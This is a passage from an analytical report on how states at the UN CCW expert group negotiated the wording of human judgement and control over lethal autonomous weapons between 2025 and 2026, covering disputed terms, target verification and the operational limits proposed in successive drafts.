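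"Involvement" is attractive because it fits how armed forces work. Many people shape what a weapon does, at different times and often without knowing each other. Engineers set its target profiles, lawyers review it, and a headquarters decides where it may fly. "Control" brings to mind one operator directing the machine. The British delegation argued similarly in September 2026, although by then the debate was about control. It said that a narrow focus on responsibility at one point in the life cycle would miss the wider governance that keeps operations lawful. Denmark considered that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but that the lawful use of an autonomous weapon always requires "some form of human involvement".

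Denmark's phrase shows why "involvement" is weak. Some form of human involvement exists in every attack, since somebody built the weapon and somebody sent it. Germany said in March 2025 that the human role must go "beyond meaningless involvement", which suggests it thought the word alone would secure little. Canada tried to strengthen the noun by adding the other two, and offered "accountable human involvement" with context-appropriate control and judgement. Perhaps many would have accepted that wording, but its substance would have come from "control" and "judgement".

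Article 36 did not object to "involvement" in 2024, and treated "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" as another way of expressing meaningful human control. This was reasonable for that sentence, which was meant to stop states from exempting a weapon on the ground that somebody had to press a key. The same noun would have been much weaker in a rule on how armed forces must behave.

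Eleven European states sponsored a 2025 working paper on the "human element". Reaching Critical Will lists them as Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. They include all seven governments behind the 2022 European paper, which called for "appropriate human control". The 2025 title contains none of the three disputed nouns, which suited a group whose members favoured different ones. Finland preferred involvement, Germany's national position referred to a "framework of human control", and Norway would have preferred "meaningful human control".

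The argument for a term as neutral as "human element" is that it lets states discuss what people must be able to do before they argue about what to call it. In March 2025, one delegation suggested that the group agree on practical measures first and choose a label later. Norway called this a fair point but wanted both, because in its view the concept of human control gives the work direction and the measures determine what the concept means. "Human element" caught on as a name for the subject, and the Chair used it in September 2026 to introduce paragraphs 35 to 38 of the draft. It would not work as the operative term of a rule, because a commander can be told to keep control of a weapon, but an order to keep a "human element" would make little sense.

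### Why other states insisted on "control"

The standard objection to "human control" is that the words appear in no IHL treaty. Pakistan conceded this in March 2025 but argued that the omission proves nothing. Until now weapons have relied on people to decide at the critical moment, so the drafters of earlier treaties assumed human control and had no reason to require it. Autonomous weapons make that assumption unsafe, and on this view a text that leaves out human control changes how the law works in practice even if it alters none of the rules.

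Türkiye made the most careful legal case for the opposing view on 1 September 2026. A rule of customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires consistent state practice and a belief among states that the law requires that practice. Türkiye supported human control over the use of force as policy but did not think it had reached that threshold. Pakistan and Türkiye could both be right, because Pakistan was calling control a condition that the existing rules depend on, while Türkiye was denying that it is a separate rule.

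Accountability was the other main reason. Pakistan asked who is responsible for an attack if the weapon picks its own target and nobody meaningfully controlled it. Panama raised the same problem about war crimes in September 2026. A supporter of "judgement" can answer, as the United States does, that the commander who decided to use the weapon is responsible. That answer works well when the commander could foresee what would happen, but less well when the weapon does something that nobody expected and nobody could stop, because a court may then hesitate to blame a person for an outcome outside their power. Portugal added a more practical reason in March 2025, which was that control is also a way of overcoming system failures. Good judgement before launch will not help with a fault that appears afterwards unless somebody can intervene or has limited the damage in advance.

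The artillery objection mostly does not apply to the ICRC's version of control, which concerns a weapon's effects. The ICRC told the group on 1 September that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. A gunner controls the effects by choosing the shell, the aim point and the moment to fire. A user of autonomous weapons would do so by restricting where and for how long the weapon operates and what it may strike. Some of the states that disliked the word "control" took it to mean operating the weapon directly, which is not what the ICRC meant.

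Israel acknowledged that "human judgement and control" could be read in more than one way, but objected that coupling the two nouns "strongly invites" a reading in which people must supervise the weapon throughout its operation. The July draft had addressed this with a sentence saying, in effect, that the phrase did not imply constant direct human control. Norway thought that clarification was a better remedy than changing the phrase. It told the group it would have preferred to build a common understanding of what the familiar words did and did not mean.

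### Whose control?

The Chair explained the reversal on the morning of 1 September, in the session that the United Nations transcribed. He said some delegations had told him that putting "human" directly before "control" led to "unclarity and ambiguity". He presented the change as half of a "package deal" with a new second sentence, which began "human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly".

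Most readers of the earlier phrase, "human judgement and control", will apply "human" to both nouns. In "control and human judgement", the adjective grammatically applies only to "judgement". The new order leaves open whether control must be human, so other sentences have to settle it.

Portugal was the first to object. Its delegate told the meeting that control "needs to be human as well" and that the reversed phrase could suggest that control was possible without a human in the loop. Portugal recognised that the second sentence already captured the point and was willing to accept the text as it stood.

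Pakistan pressed the point harder that afternoon, arguing that people take measures of control just as they make judgements. People draw the boundaries of the area, limit the duration, set the target profile and keep the means to deactivate the weapon, and "there is no other actor who would do these things". It warned that if a text attaches "human" to one noun but not the other, a reader may conclude that the difference is deliberate and that "a machine could control itself". The fear was plausible, because lawyers commonly read legal texts this way.

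Pakistan's second complaint was that judgement should come first, because judgement determines what the law requires and control makes the judgement effective. Egypt thought the new order could reduce judgement to an afterthought, with a weapon passing as compliant "on the basis of technical control mechanisms alone". Austria found the inversion illogical because a person has to judge a situation before deciding what control it needs. The argument about sequence is weaker than the one about grammar, because moving "human" away from "control" changes the content of the text and swapping the two nouns does not. Writers do not always list things in the order in which they happen, and Japan supported the reversal even though it agreed that judgement comes before control. South Africa preferred a text that explicitly reflected "both human judgement and human control", which would have met the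 grammatical objection whichever noun came first.

The United Kingdom replied to Portugal that it understood the concern, but that "human mechanisms of control are only one facet" of the controls that compliance with IHL may require. Others are built into the weapon. In the British view, the judgement must remain human, and controls of every kind put that judgement into effect. The United States relied on the ordinary meaning of "control" and on the group's past agreements, which had never included "human control". Italy would have preferred the earlier wording but accepted that the new order allowed for indirect forms of control.

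This exchange reflects two meanings of "control". The word can mean a person's power over events, or a mechanism that keeps a machine within limits, as a thermostat controls a boiler. According to the United Nations transcript, Finland gave an example of the second meaning the same afternoon. Its delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return for its human user, but that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could still abort the attack after that point. Pakistan had warned that a machine might control itself, whereas Finland described this as a safeguard. Finland had a point, since families are safer from a munition that can recognise them and hold its fire than from one that cannot.

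In a simple case, the two meanings lead to the same result. When an officer programs a munition to stay within a five-kilometre square, Pakistan can call the limit human control because the officer set it, and the United Kingdom can call it a technical measure that gives effect to the officer's judgement. The results differ if the munition redraws the square by itself. Under "human judgement and control", a critic would object that no person set the new limits. Under "control and human judgement", taken alone, the user could reply that an officer had exercised judgement before launch and that the software had supplied the control since.

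### What "command and control" has to do with it

Military usage provided a further argument for leaving "control" without an adjective. "Command and control" is the standard term for a commander's authority over forces and the arrangements for exercising it. Control in this sense consists of orders, procedures and reports that run through an organisation. The British delegation drew on this usage when it supported the Chair's new word order, "control and human judgement", which in its view better reflected how states control their armed forces and the capabilities those forces use.

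Military usage does not support the idea of control without people, though. The first rolling text required a "responsible chain of human command and control", and the United Nations transcript records Armenia welcoming a "responsible human chain of command and control" in the revised draft of 3 September 2026. Since "human" describes the whole chain in the later phrase, it would be odd to argue from military practice that "control" does not need the word elsewhere in the same draft.

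States also disagreed on what "control" adds to "command". Spain wanted the text to refer only to the chain of command. Its ambassador argued that there are not two separate chains, and that whoever commands has the inherent responsibility to control. The Chair saw a practical difference, explaining in another United Nations transcript that he had in mind the people who actually control the systems, who may be different from those in the wider chain of command. For example, a technician at a remote console might be able to shut down a munition without having any authority over the unit that launched it.

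If the Chair was right, the two imaginary operators could work together to meet Pakistan's definition. One would see the road and make the legal judgement, then reach the other, who has the button, in time to act on it. A text that treats judgement and control as separate notions allows for this arrangement, which is common enough in modern forces, but also makes it easier for each operator to believe that the other is responsible.

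### The sentence after the phrase

Several governments accepted the reversed phrase only because the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control. Greece could support it "as the text clarifies that such control is exercised by humans". Spain and Canada also made their agreement depend on that sentence, and Peru ruled out any wording that suggested the system itself could exercise control.

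The Israeli and American proposals both left human beings, not the machine, in control, so the two states were closer to the other side on this point than the dispute over word order suggests. Israel's proposal for the paragraph kept the words "human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly". The American proposal had human beings giving effect to their judgements through control.

They disputed the condition attached to the sentence. In the Chair's version, people could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use would comply with IHL. The United States and Israel objected that existing law does not require a specific determination of this kind. Pakistan thought the condition was too weak, because a state could make the determination once, in good faith, and treat it as a substitute for control.

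The word "indirectly" could also cover the munition that redraws its own search area. Its user could argue that the officer who approved the software controls the new boundaries indirectly, through that software. Nigeria asked for wording to prevent "nominal or ineffective human involvement" from counting as indirect control, and Bangladesh did not want the human role to become "merely remote or procedural". The Czech Republic, which supported the reversal, said that a machine may identify and classify objects by parameters that people have set, but that states must not read "indirect control" as permission to transfer the legal judgement to another autonomous system. On the Czech reading, the munition could move its search area within conditions that people had assessed beforehand, but it could not decide for itself that a new area was lawful to attack.

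## "Context-appropriate": how much control, and at what moment

The words "judgement" and "control" do not indicate how much of either is required. In the rolling text, the adjective "context-appropriate" was meant to address this by making the necessary control depend on where and when armed forces used the weapon, and against what target. They would need more control where civilians might be nearby, where the target looked much like a civilian object, or where the weapon might behave unexpectedly. Less might be enough, or all that was possible, when a threat left only seconds to respond.

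The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships, entered service in 1980 and finds, tracks and fires at its targets without operator input during an engagement. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observes that armed forces have so far used such weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. On the open sea, a crew may have enough control if it decides when to switch the gun on and which directions it covers. A crew that sends a loitering munition over a town to look for army lorries would need much more control, because civilian lorries look similar and people move about while the munition searches.

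### A sliding scale and a minimum

"Meaningful" human control sets a minimum for every situation. If people cannot have enough of a part in an attack for it to count as control, nobody may use the weapon. "Context-appropriate" control varies with the situation and has no stated minimum. It could require more than "meaningful" control does when a weapon is used over a town, but in a very fast battle a government could argue that the appropriate amount of human control is close to none.

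According to the United Nations transcript, Sweden told the group in March 2025 that "context-appropriate human control and judgment" captured both the need for meaningful human control and the need to adapt to the circumstances. Stop Killer Robots preferred "meaningful" but accepted that "context-appropriate" might express the same idea. It cautioned that such words can have particular meanings in national policies. One example is the Pentagon's directive, which lets the department itself decide what level of judgement is "appropriate".

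Australia accepted "context-appropriate" as a pragmatic compromise and rejected "meaningful human control" as vague and open to different interpretations. South Korea made a similar complaint about the compromise, calling it a "long and complex term" on which there was no consensus. Neither adjective sets a limit in minutes or square kilometres. Under "meaningful", a state that had used a weapon with very little control would have to show that this control was enough, whereas under "context-appropriate" it could also argue that the circumstances allowed no more.

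Support for the compromise grew during 2025 but did not become general. Sierra Leone backed it in March. If "context-appropriate" failed to win consensus, however, it wanted to return to the language its group of states had recommended earlier, presumably "meaningful human control". In September India (2025) objected that the phrase introduced "a concept or a term of a fundamental nature", and recalled that the group had agreed on "human judgement" in 2019. Two months later *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a joint paper for the annual meeting of states parties, noted "growing convergence" around the phrase.

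### The Chair's questions of May 2025

In May 2025 the Chair issued a background paper (listed by Reaching Critical Will as CCW/GGE.1/2025/CRP.1) on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and on the weapon's critical functions, which are identifying, selecting and engaging targets. He used it to prepare an open consultation on 28 May. There he asked, as he had in March, whether people must control the weapon directly or whether indirect control can be enough in some situations, even if exercised before the weapon selects a target. He also asked again which features of the context should determine the level of judgement and control.

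Human Rights Watch told the consultation that the questions about directness were hard to answer because the Chair had not defined his terms. The paper implied that a "kill switch", which lets an operator stop the weapon, was direct control, and that parameters set in advance were indirect control. It was unclear whether these were the only examples.

Human Rights Watch agreed that absolute human control was unnecessary, but doubted that either a kill switch or parameters would be sufficient alone. A kill switch is useful only if the operator has time to press it. The Chair's paper acknowledged that the effectiveness of parameters depends on their quality, and Human Rights Watch added that they become less effective the earlier they are set. It therefore wanted people to exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before".

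For a munition that searches for hours, "the time of attack" could mean the launch or the strike, and an estimate of civilian harm made at launch may be useless three hours later. Human Rights Watch probably meant a time close to the strike, because its example was a user weighing civilian harm against military advantage in a rapidly changing environment.

Human Rights Watch accepted that populated areas raise the risk, but distrusted the argument that armed forces could safely use autonomous weapons elsewhere. Advocates of cluster munitions had often said those weapons would be safe against tanks in a desert, but states that acquired them used them repeatedly in cities and towns. This is a good reason to restrict what states build and own, but a weaker objection to varying the amount of control by context. A rule that required strict control in towns would also have forbidden the misuse,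 though it might not have prevented it.

Human Rights Watch also argued that the level of human judgement and control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around". Under this approach, a crew whose munition has no recall link would ask where so little control is acceptable, and would keep the munition away from the town. A strict reading of "context-appropriate" leads to the same result, because use near the town requires a recall link and the munition has none. The approaches differ when the context makes control difficult, for instance because the enemy is jamming radio signals. A government could then cite the jamming to argue that less control was appropriate, while Human Rights Watch would treat it as a reason not to launch.

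States still disagreed on the Chair's questions when the group met for its last session. On 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Canada said that control could be direct or indirect and that people could act before or during an attack. It said the context determined how much control they needed and in what form. The United Arab Emirates warned against a single model of human control for all circumstances.

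Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a "critical legal loophole" because it would let machines carry out attacks without active real-time supervision. It also feared that armed forces would invoke the operational context to lower the threshold, and wanted a core of control that no context could reduce. It recognised the practical difficulties, however, and welcomed attempts at a compromise. A requirement for real-time control, taken literally, would rule out weapons that respond faster than a person can, including the air defence system in Singapore's example, regardless of how much risk they pose to civilians.

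### Control over a weapon that acts "without intervention"

The GGE on LAWS rolling text appears to contradict itself. The December 2025 version covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target with no operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks", yet it also calls for human judgement and control over them. A weapon that requires such intervention seems to fall outside the text, but it is hard to see how people could control a weapon without intervening.

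The words "in the execution of these tasks" exclude people only from the work that the weapon does after activation. Before that, people decide whether to use it, plan the mission and choose what it may attack. The text adds that a weapon can still meet the characterisation when an operator sets the parameters of its targets. For example, an officer might set a munition to search one road for tanks for 15 minutes. Nobody intervenes when it finds and attacks a tank, but the officer has decided what it can look for and where.

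Setting parameters is therefore too little to count as "intervention" in Box I, but it counts towards "control" in Box III. The two boxes are consistent because Box I describes what the weapon can do and Box III describes what its users should do. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel gave a full account of this model of control on 1 September 2026. In its view, people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design and operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon, without supervising every stage of the operation.

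Box I limits what the rest of the text can require. It covers only weapons that can engage targets without intervention. A weapon that needed a person's approval before each strike would not be covered, so the text cannot sensibly require that approval for the weapons it does cover. The text could still require a veto, because a weapon that attacks unless somebody stops it can act without intervention, and a rule could require its crew to watch it.

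The characterisation of a weapon as autonomous depends on what it can do without people, and its users need not let it do everything it can. Singapore overlooked this when it objected that a human capacity to act throughout the operation would contradict the notion of autonomy. Its practical objection, that no person can intervene meaningfully within a few seconds, is stronger.

Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that a few participants in the January consultation wanted people always to retain judgement and control in relation to the critical functions, which would go further than the December text. This demand is compatible with Box I if setting the target profile is enough to meet it, but it amounts to a ban on the weapons the text describes if a person must approve each selection.

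### Verifying the object the weapon will strike

Human control during planning and activation is enough only if people can finish their legal assessments by then. Sari argues that they cannot finish one of the most important, verifying the target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify "the objectives to be attacked".

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari divides this duty into four tasks. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable the information is, determine the target's legal status, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one whose status they determined. Sari calls the last task individuation. An officer may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream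 van.

A person who has already chosen the target can complete all four tasks before launch. If the weapon will choose the target, nobody knows at activation which object it will be. The user can determine the legal status of a category, build a target profile and set the confidence required for a match, but the weapon has to match the individual object to the profile later. Sari concludes that the user cannot fully discharge the duty at activation. Proportionality raises the same problem, because the expected civilian harm depends on where the actual target is and what surrounds it.

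Users of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile air defence systems, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided in advance that such radars are lawful targets and how good a match must be, but the Harpy selects the particular radar it attacks.

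Sari's argument depends first on the premise that the duty concerns a particular object, not a category. The wording of Article 57 and national practice both support this. Norway's military manual requires a planned attack to locate "the right person", and the American manual requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb wartime leader, the appeal judges considered what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object attacked. However, these authorities mostly assume that a person has chosen the target, so they are less conclusive about a weapon that selects its own.

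A defender of parameters could accept the premise and rely on the word "feasible". An officer who restricts a munition to military radars in an area without civilians may have done everything possible before launch. Singapore argued similarly on 1 September that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". The argument works well for proportionality, where Article 57 itself refers to expected harm. It works less well for verification, because the attacker's choice of weapon may be the only reason a further check is not feasible. A crew that could have sent a drone with a camera and an operator instead cannot easily claim that nobody could have looked at the vehicle.

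The other premise, that the user does not know the specific target at activation, is true of any weapon that chooses from a category, but how much this matters varies. A signal that matches a hostile air defence radar is strong evidence of what is sending it, so the Harpy's users have little left to verify. Another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, can learn what types of target look like and compare them with its camera images. Appearance is only a proxy for legal status, which leaves more room for error. If a bus sometimes carries soldiers, its appearance is almost no help in judging whether it is a lawful target at a given time. Parameters can therefore provide nearly all the verification needed in some contexts and very little in others, which is a reasonable argument for wording like "context-appropriate".

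### What may happen after activation

The ICRC draws a stricter conclusion from the need for human judgement. As Sari describes its position paper, an attack begins when the weapon is activated, and users must be satisfied at that point that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and period of operation. They may leave technical tasks to the machine but must determine lawfulness themselves. The tight limits the ICRC proposes would make this assessment realistic.

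Sari replies that there is nothing specific to classify at activation, and that the ICRC expects attackers to keep gathering and analysing information during an attack, so far as feasible. Once the weapon is operating alone, only the weapon can do this. If people had to make every legal determination before activation, but some could be made only afterwards, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which is not the ICRC's view.

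The ICRC could reply that, in a small area with no civilian vehicles, an officer who decides that any tank is a lawful target has in effect classified every tank the munition might find. The munition still has to establish that the object is a tank, but the ICRC could call this a technical task. Sari would answer that fact and law cannot be neatly separated in verification. The disagreement has few practical consequences for tanks on an empty road, but it matters much more for targets whose status changes with their use.

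Sari sees three options for legal assessments that remain after activation. The weapon can return the decision to a person, which Sari considers self-defeating because it slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, although it is widely agreed that current systems cannot make the value judgements proportionality requires. Or its makers can program it to break off the attack in any situation it cannot assess, including any where harm to civilians or civilian objects is expected. To keep the last two options open, Sari wanted the group to clarify that states may delegate legal assessments to a weapon. The June 2026 draft required "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which Sari reads to mean that a human must answer for the assessment but need not perform every part of it.

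The gap at activation does not by itself support that conclusion. Norway recognised a similar gap on 1 September and wanted people to fill it. One of the Chair's conditions was that people "determine" from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with the law. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway objected because this suggested that a determination before activation was always enough. Norway thought it was sometimes enough, but Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. Norway proposed that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgements "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

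Ireland had proposed similar wording, under which people would keep this capacity "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore and Finland feared that this meant people must be able to intervene at any moment. Norway replied that it read the phrase more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. The law may require no further judgement after activation for a missile about to hit a ship, but it probably requires one if families arrive beside a tank ten minutes into a munition's flight.

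The Norwegian reading is the most convincing, but it too has a gap. A crew without a video feed will not learn that the families have arrived, and could say that it never had a reason to reassess. The wording would work only if users also had a duty to watch the weapon whenever possible.

As a partial concession, the United States proposed that armed forces, where feasible, take measures to change or call off an attack under way, or to monitor the weapon and intervene. It presented this as a response to Ireland's concern that a long time could pass between the human judgement and the weapon's effects. However, it said these measures were "at times not feasible", unlike three it considered always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. Israel wanted a narrower sentence that addressed only whether the use complied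 with the law.

### Control "throughout the life cycle"

The December 2025 GGE on LAWS text also recommended that states ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle". A weapon's life cycle runs from design through testing, purchase and use to withdrawal from service. Italy took the broadest view in March 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, it wanted states to retain human control "at all times" and over the whole life cycle, including the political direction of the work before development begins. France supported mentioning development because this made clear that human control should be present throughout.

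Pakistan gave the fullest legal argument for starting control during development. Some delegations had said that IHL mainly concerns the use of weapons. Pakistan replied that they were thinking of the rules on targeting, and that IHL also contains rules on weapons themselves. It cited the duty to review weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which begins during development. It also argued that if designers leave a bias in the software, the weapon may discriminate whatever the commander does. South Korea opposed adding "development and use" throughout the text regardless of the subject of each clause, and said the United States, India and Australia shared its view.

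The phrase can mean that people must exercise control at every stage or, more loosely, that the controls exercised at various stages add up to enough. Italy's "at all times" fits the stricter meaning, while the British and Israeli statements of September 2026 fit the looser one because they counted design and governance among the ways of controlling a weapon. Under the looser meaning, a state could answer a complaint about an unsupervised munition by pointing to years of careful testing. Tests can show that the munition usually recognises tanks, but not who is sheltering beside one during a given attack. This is why Human Rights Watch insisted on control at the time of attack, and why Cameroon told the group that control was more than "an act at the moment of launching".

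Norway tried to combine both meanings in its proposal of 1 September, which let people exercise control at different stages of the life cycle but still required them to judge whether the use was lawful "in the circumstances of its use". Earlier control would support the later judgement without replacing it. In its August paper, the ICRC defended the draft's life-cycle paragraphs on a similar basis, saying that realistic testing and reliable targeting functions were essential to ensuring that "human control is meaningful".

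The adopted report seems to keep the two subjects further apart. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair mentioned the life cycle only in connection with measures to reduce risk when he presented the report to the Review Conference's preparatory meeting. He described the requirement of control and human judgement separately.

### How the adjective disappeared

"Context-appropriate" was removed from the main sentence between 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026. Laura Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the Chair distributed a revised Box III on the Wednesday evening of the March session and that delegations debated it over the next two days. Delegations also held informal consultations without civil society that week, and more talks followed before June. The Chair does not appear to have publicly explained the deletion.

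The most likely reason is that he replaced a disputed label with a description of its meaning. According to Sari, paragraph 12 of the June text required human judgement and control at a level suited to both the weapon and the situation in which armed forces used it. This describes what "context-appropriate" meant. Sari adds that delegations had repeatedly complained that the concept was vague, and a coined phrase looked more like a new legal standard than an ordinary description did. India's objection to a new "term of a fundamental nature" also supports this explanation.

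The duty did not become as strict as the loss of "context-appropriate" suggests, because the Chair kept the caveat in other words and the July draft still disclaimed constant direct control. Finland had called the adjective a necessary caveat in March 2025, and a plain requirement of "human judgement and control" would not let a state use context as an excuse. Supporters of a fixed minimum had not won either. In September, Belgium reminded the group that even "human judgement and control" was a compromise for states that had first asked for "meaningful human control".

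The change in August probably did more to weaken the duty. The Chair's suggestions that month put context in a separate paragraph, 37, which listed factors that "should be considered", including the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole. Under the June wording, a critic could say that the level of control over a munition was too low for a crowded town. Under paragraph 37 alone, the crew could answer that it had considered the town and decided that the control was sufficient. The critic would then have to show that the attack was unlawful, or rely on the neighbouring paragraphs.

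According to the United Nations transcript, states tried both to strengthen and to weaken paragraph 37. Austria, supported by Pakistan and Colombia, wanted to replace "entails" with "requires". Belgium proposed adding the circumstances in which armed forces use the weapon. Israel wanted to add "measures implemented prior to use", which would let a state cite its planning to justify less control later. Israel was also open to an American suggestion that users consider the factors in good faith, based on the information reasonably available at the time.

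In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had already treated the substance of the standard as more important than "the specific term". Sari argued that a shallow definition could be worse than none, and was content to leave the concept open and expected states to work out the details. Russia also wanted to leave the details to states, but for its own reasons. A few days after the adoption, it called human control important for compliance with IHL but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods".

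## Limits on targets, time, area and changes to the mission

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the expert group concluded in its May 2023 report that states should limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations. The group also recommended adequate training for operators. Three years later, Russia wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" of control to states, although the group had already agreed on several of them.

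A commander can set these limits before launch, so they give people some control over a weapon that nobody supervises in flight. Allowing fewer types of target gives the software fewer chances to misidentify something as a target. A shorter operation leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date, and a smaller area is easier to check for civilians. Operators also need training, because they cannot set sensible limits without knowing what the weapon gets wrong.

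The 2023 wording used "should". A previous chair had proposed "shall" in a summary of the 2020 round of work, according to Digital Watch. The proposal would have required states to ensure that a human operator or commander exercised judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon and the parameters of its use. The chair listed it as a possible basis for consensus, but the round ended without an agreed report.

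### The five measures of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 expanded the 2023 limits into five measures, lettered A to E in paragraph 7 of Box III.

Measure A required the weapon to be operated under a responsible chain of command and control. A human had to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets, and there had to be "due regard for ethical considerations". This addressed the risk that everyone involved in a launch assumes someone else has checked that it is lawful. The measure did not require a person to approve each target, because an officer can assess those effects before launch.

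Measure B was to ensure that the people responsible for using the weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. They were to do this partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon could undertake autonomously. The limit on engagements was not in the 2023 list, as Digital Watch summarises it.

A weapon limited to one type of target still selects which objects of that type to attack, so it remains within the characterisation. The Chair explained this on 4 September 2026, in a meeting that the United Nations transcribed. He said the words "specific group of targets" in the characterisation mean targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, rather than a category within which the weapon selects objects. The text therefore applies if a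 commander sets a munition to search for tanks, but it may not apply if she sends it against one tank company that her scouts have found.

Measure C was to ensure that the weapon could not "significantly" modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. Mission parameters are limits that people set, such as the search area. The danger is that a weapon could gradually drift from the mission its commander approved.

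Measure D was to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it had a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

Measure E was to confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects". IHL uses a different term, "military objectives", and an object can be one by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature. A hill may become one because it overlooks a road (location), a hotel because an army plans to turn it into a headquarters (purpose), and a bus because it is carrying soldiers (use). The ICRC understood measure E as a restriction to objectives by nature. If "military objects" had meant all military objectives, the restriction would have added little to the principle of distinction, which already rules out attacks on anything else.

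The ICRC's reading would prevent an army from using an autonomous weapon against civilian lorries that the enemy had requisitioned to carry ammunition, although the lorries are lawful targets while they carry it. The ICRC sees this as the purpose of the rule, since the lorries may be back in civilian service when the weapon finds them.

The December text covered training in Boxes IV and V, as part of understanding the weapon's capabilities and promoting accountability. Paragraph 7 did not include it.

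The words "States should ensure" introduced all five measures, which made them recommendations, and "inter alia" left the list open-ended. Paragraph 8 used "must", but only to require states to take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account. A government that considered a time limit and decided against one would have complied with paragraph 8 while disregarding a recommendation in paragraph 7.

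### What survived into the final report

Paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft report listed four measures, in sub-paragraphs (a) to (d). Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, described them as oversight by a responsible chain of command, operational restrictions, assurances that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise it. The draft no longer included the restriction to military objects, but its rule on changes was broader, covering targets as well as mission parameters.

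Human Rights Watch asked states to adopt the draft in that form or a stronger one. The ICRC wrote in August that the level of detail in the four sub-paragraphs "must not be lost".

Some of this wording was cut. The table compares the three texts. Its last column is based on cuts reported by Human Rights Watch, by France at the Review Conference's preparatory meeting, and by Hankyoreh 21, which compared the June 2026 text with the final report that appeared on 14 September.

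| Measure | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of command and human legal assessment | A, with ethical considerations | (a), with ethical considerations | Ethical considerations cut |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | B, with a defined perimeter in E | (b) | No reported cut |
| Limit on the number of engagements | B | (b) | Cut |
| No major change without a human | C, for mission parameters | (c), for targets and mission parameters | Cut |
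| Deactivation | D, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | (d), or neutralisation | No reported cut |
| Restriction to military objects | E | Absent | No reported return |

Panama regretted the absence of some of the operational guidance on applying human judgement and control, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting. At the same meeting, Italy pointed to measures that "concretely translate these concepts". Both descriptions are fair, because the final report keeps a list of measures but shortens it.

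The measures probably remained recommendations. On 4 September Türkiye listed six paragraphs that used "must", and the paragraph containing the measures was not among them, though Türkiye said its list was incomplete.

### How the limits work together

A hypothetical operation shows what each limit contributes. A commander wants to send an armed drone with eight missiles to search for tanks. Her planners estimate that at most 60 civilians could be within the lethal radius of any single strike in a nearby town on market day, 20 in the surrounding farmland by day, and 5 there before the workers arrive at six in the morning.

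If *N* is the maximum number of strikes and *H* is the most civilians one strike could kill, total civilian deaths cannot exceed *N* × *H*.

| Limits on the drone | *N* | *H* | Upper bound on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 60 | 480 |
| Farmland only | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Farmland, before six | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Farmland, before six, two engagements | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The limits on area and time reduce *H*, because they determine who might be near a strike. The cap on engagements reduces *N*. With only the cap, the upper bound would be 2 × 60, or 120 deaths, since the drone could fire both missiles into the market.

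Proportionality depends on expected harm, which is usually far below the upper bound. Suppose vehicles that match the drone's target profile appear at a rate of 0.1 per square kilometre per hour. In an area of 10 square kilometres over two hours, planners would expect 0.1 × 10 × 2, or two matches. If each strike kills an average of 0.5 civilians, the expected harm is about one civilian death. Halving either the area or the duration would halve that figure.

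The cap is most useful if the forecast is wrong. If eight matching vehicles drive into the area together, a drone without a cap could fire all its missiles, raising the expected harm to four deaths. With a cap of two strikes, the expected harm would stay at one death. If the vehicles are tanks, the extra strikes bring a larger military advantage, so the higher figure may still be proportionate. But if they are tractors that the software has mistaken for tanks, the drone may well repeat the mistake eight times. The cap gives people a chance to notice the error after the second strike.

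These calculations assume that the drone stays within its limits. If it can move its search area into the town, *H* returns to 60 and the bound returns to 120 deaths, even with the cap. The rule against unapproved changes therefore kept the other limits effective.

### The cap on engagements

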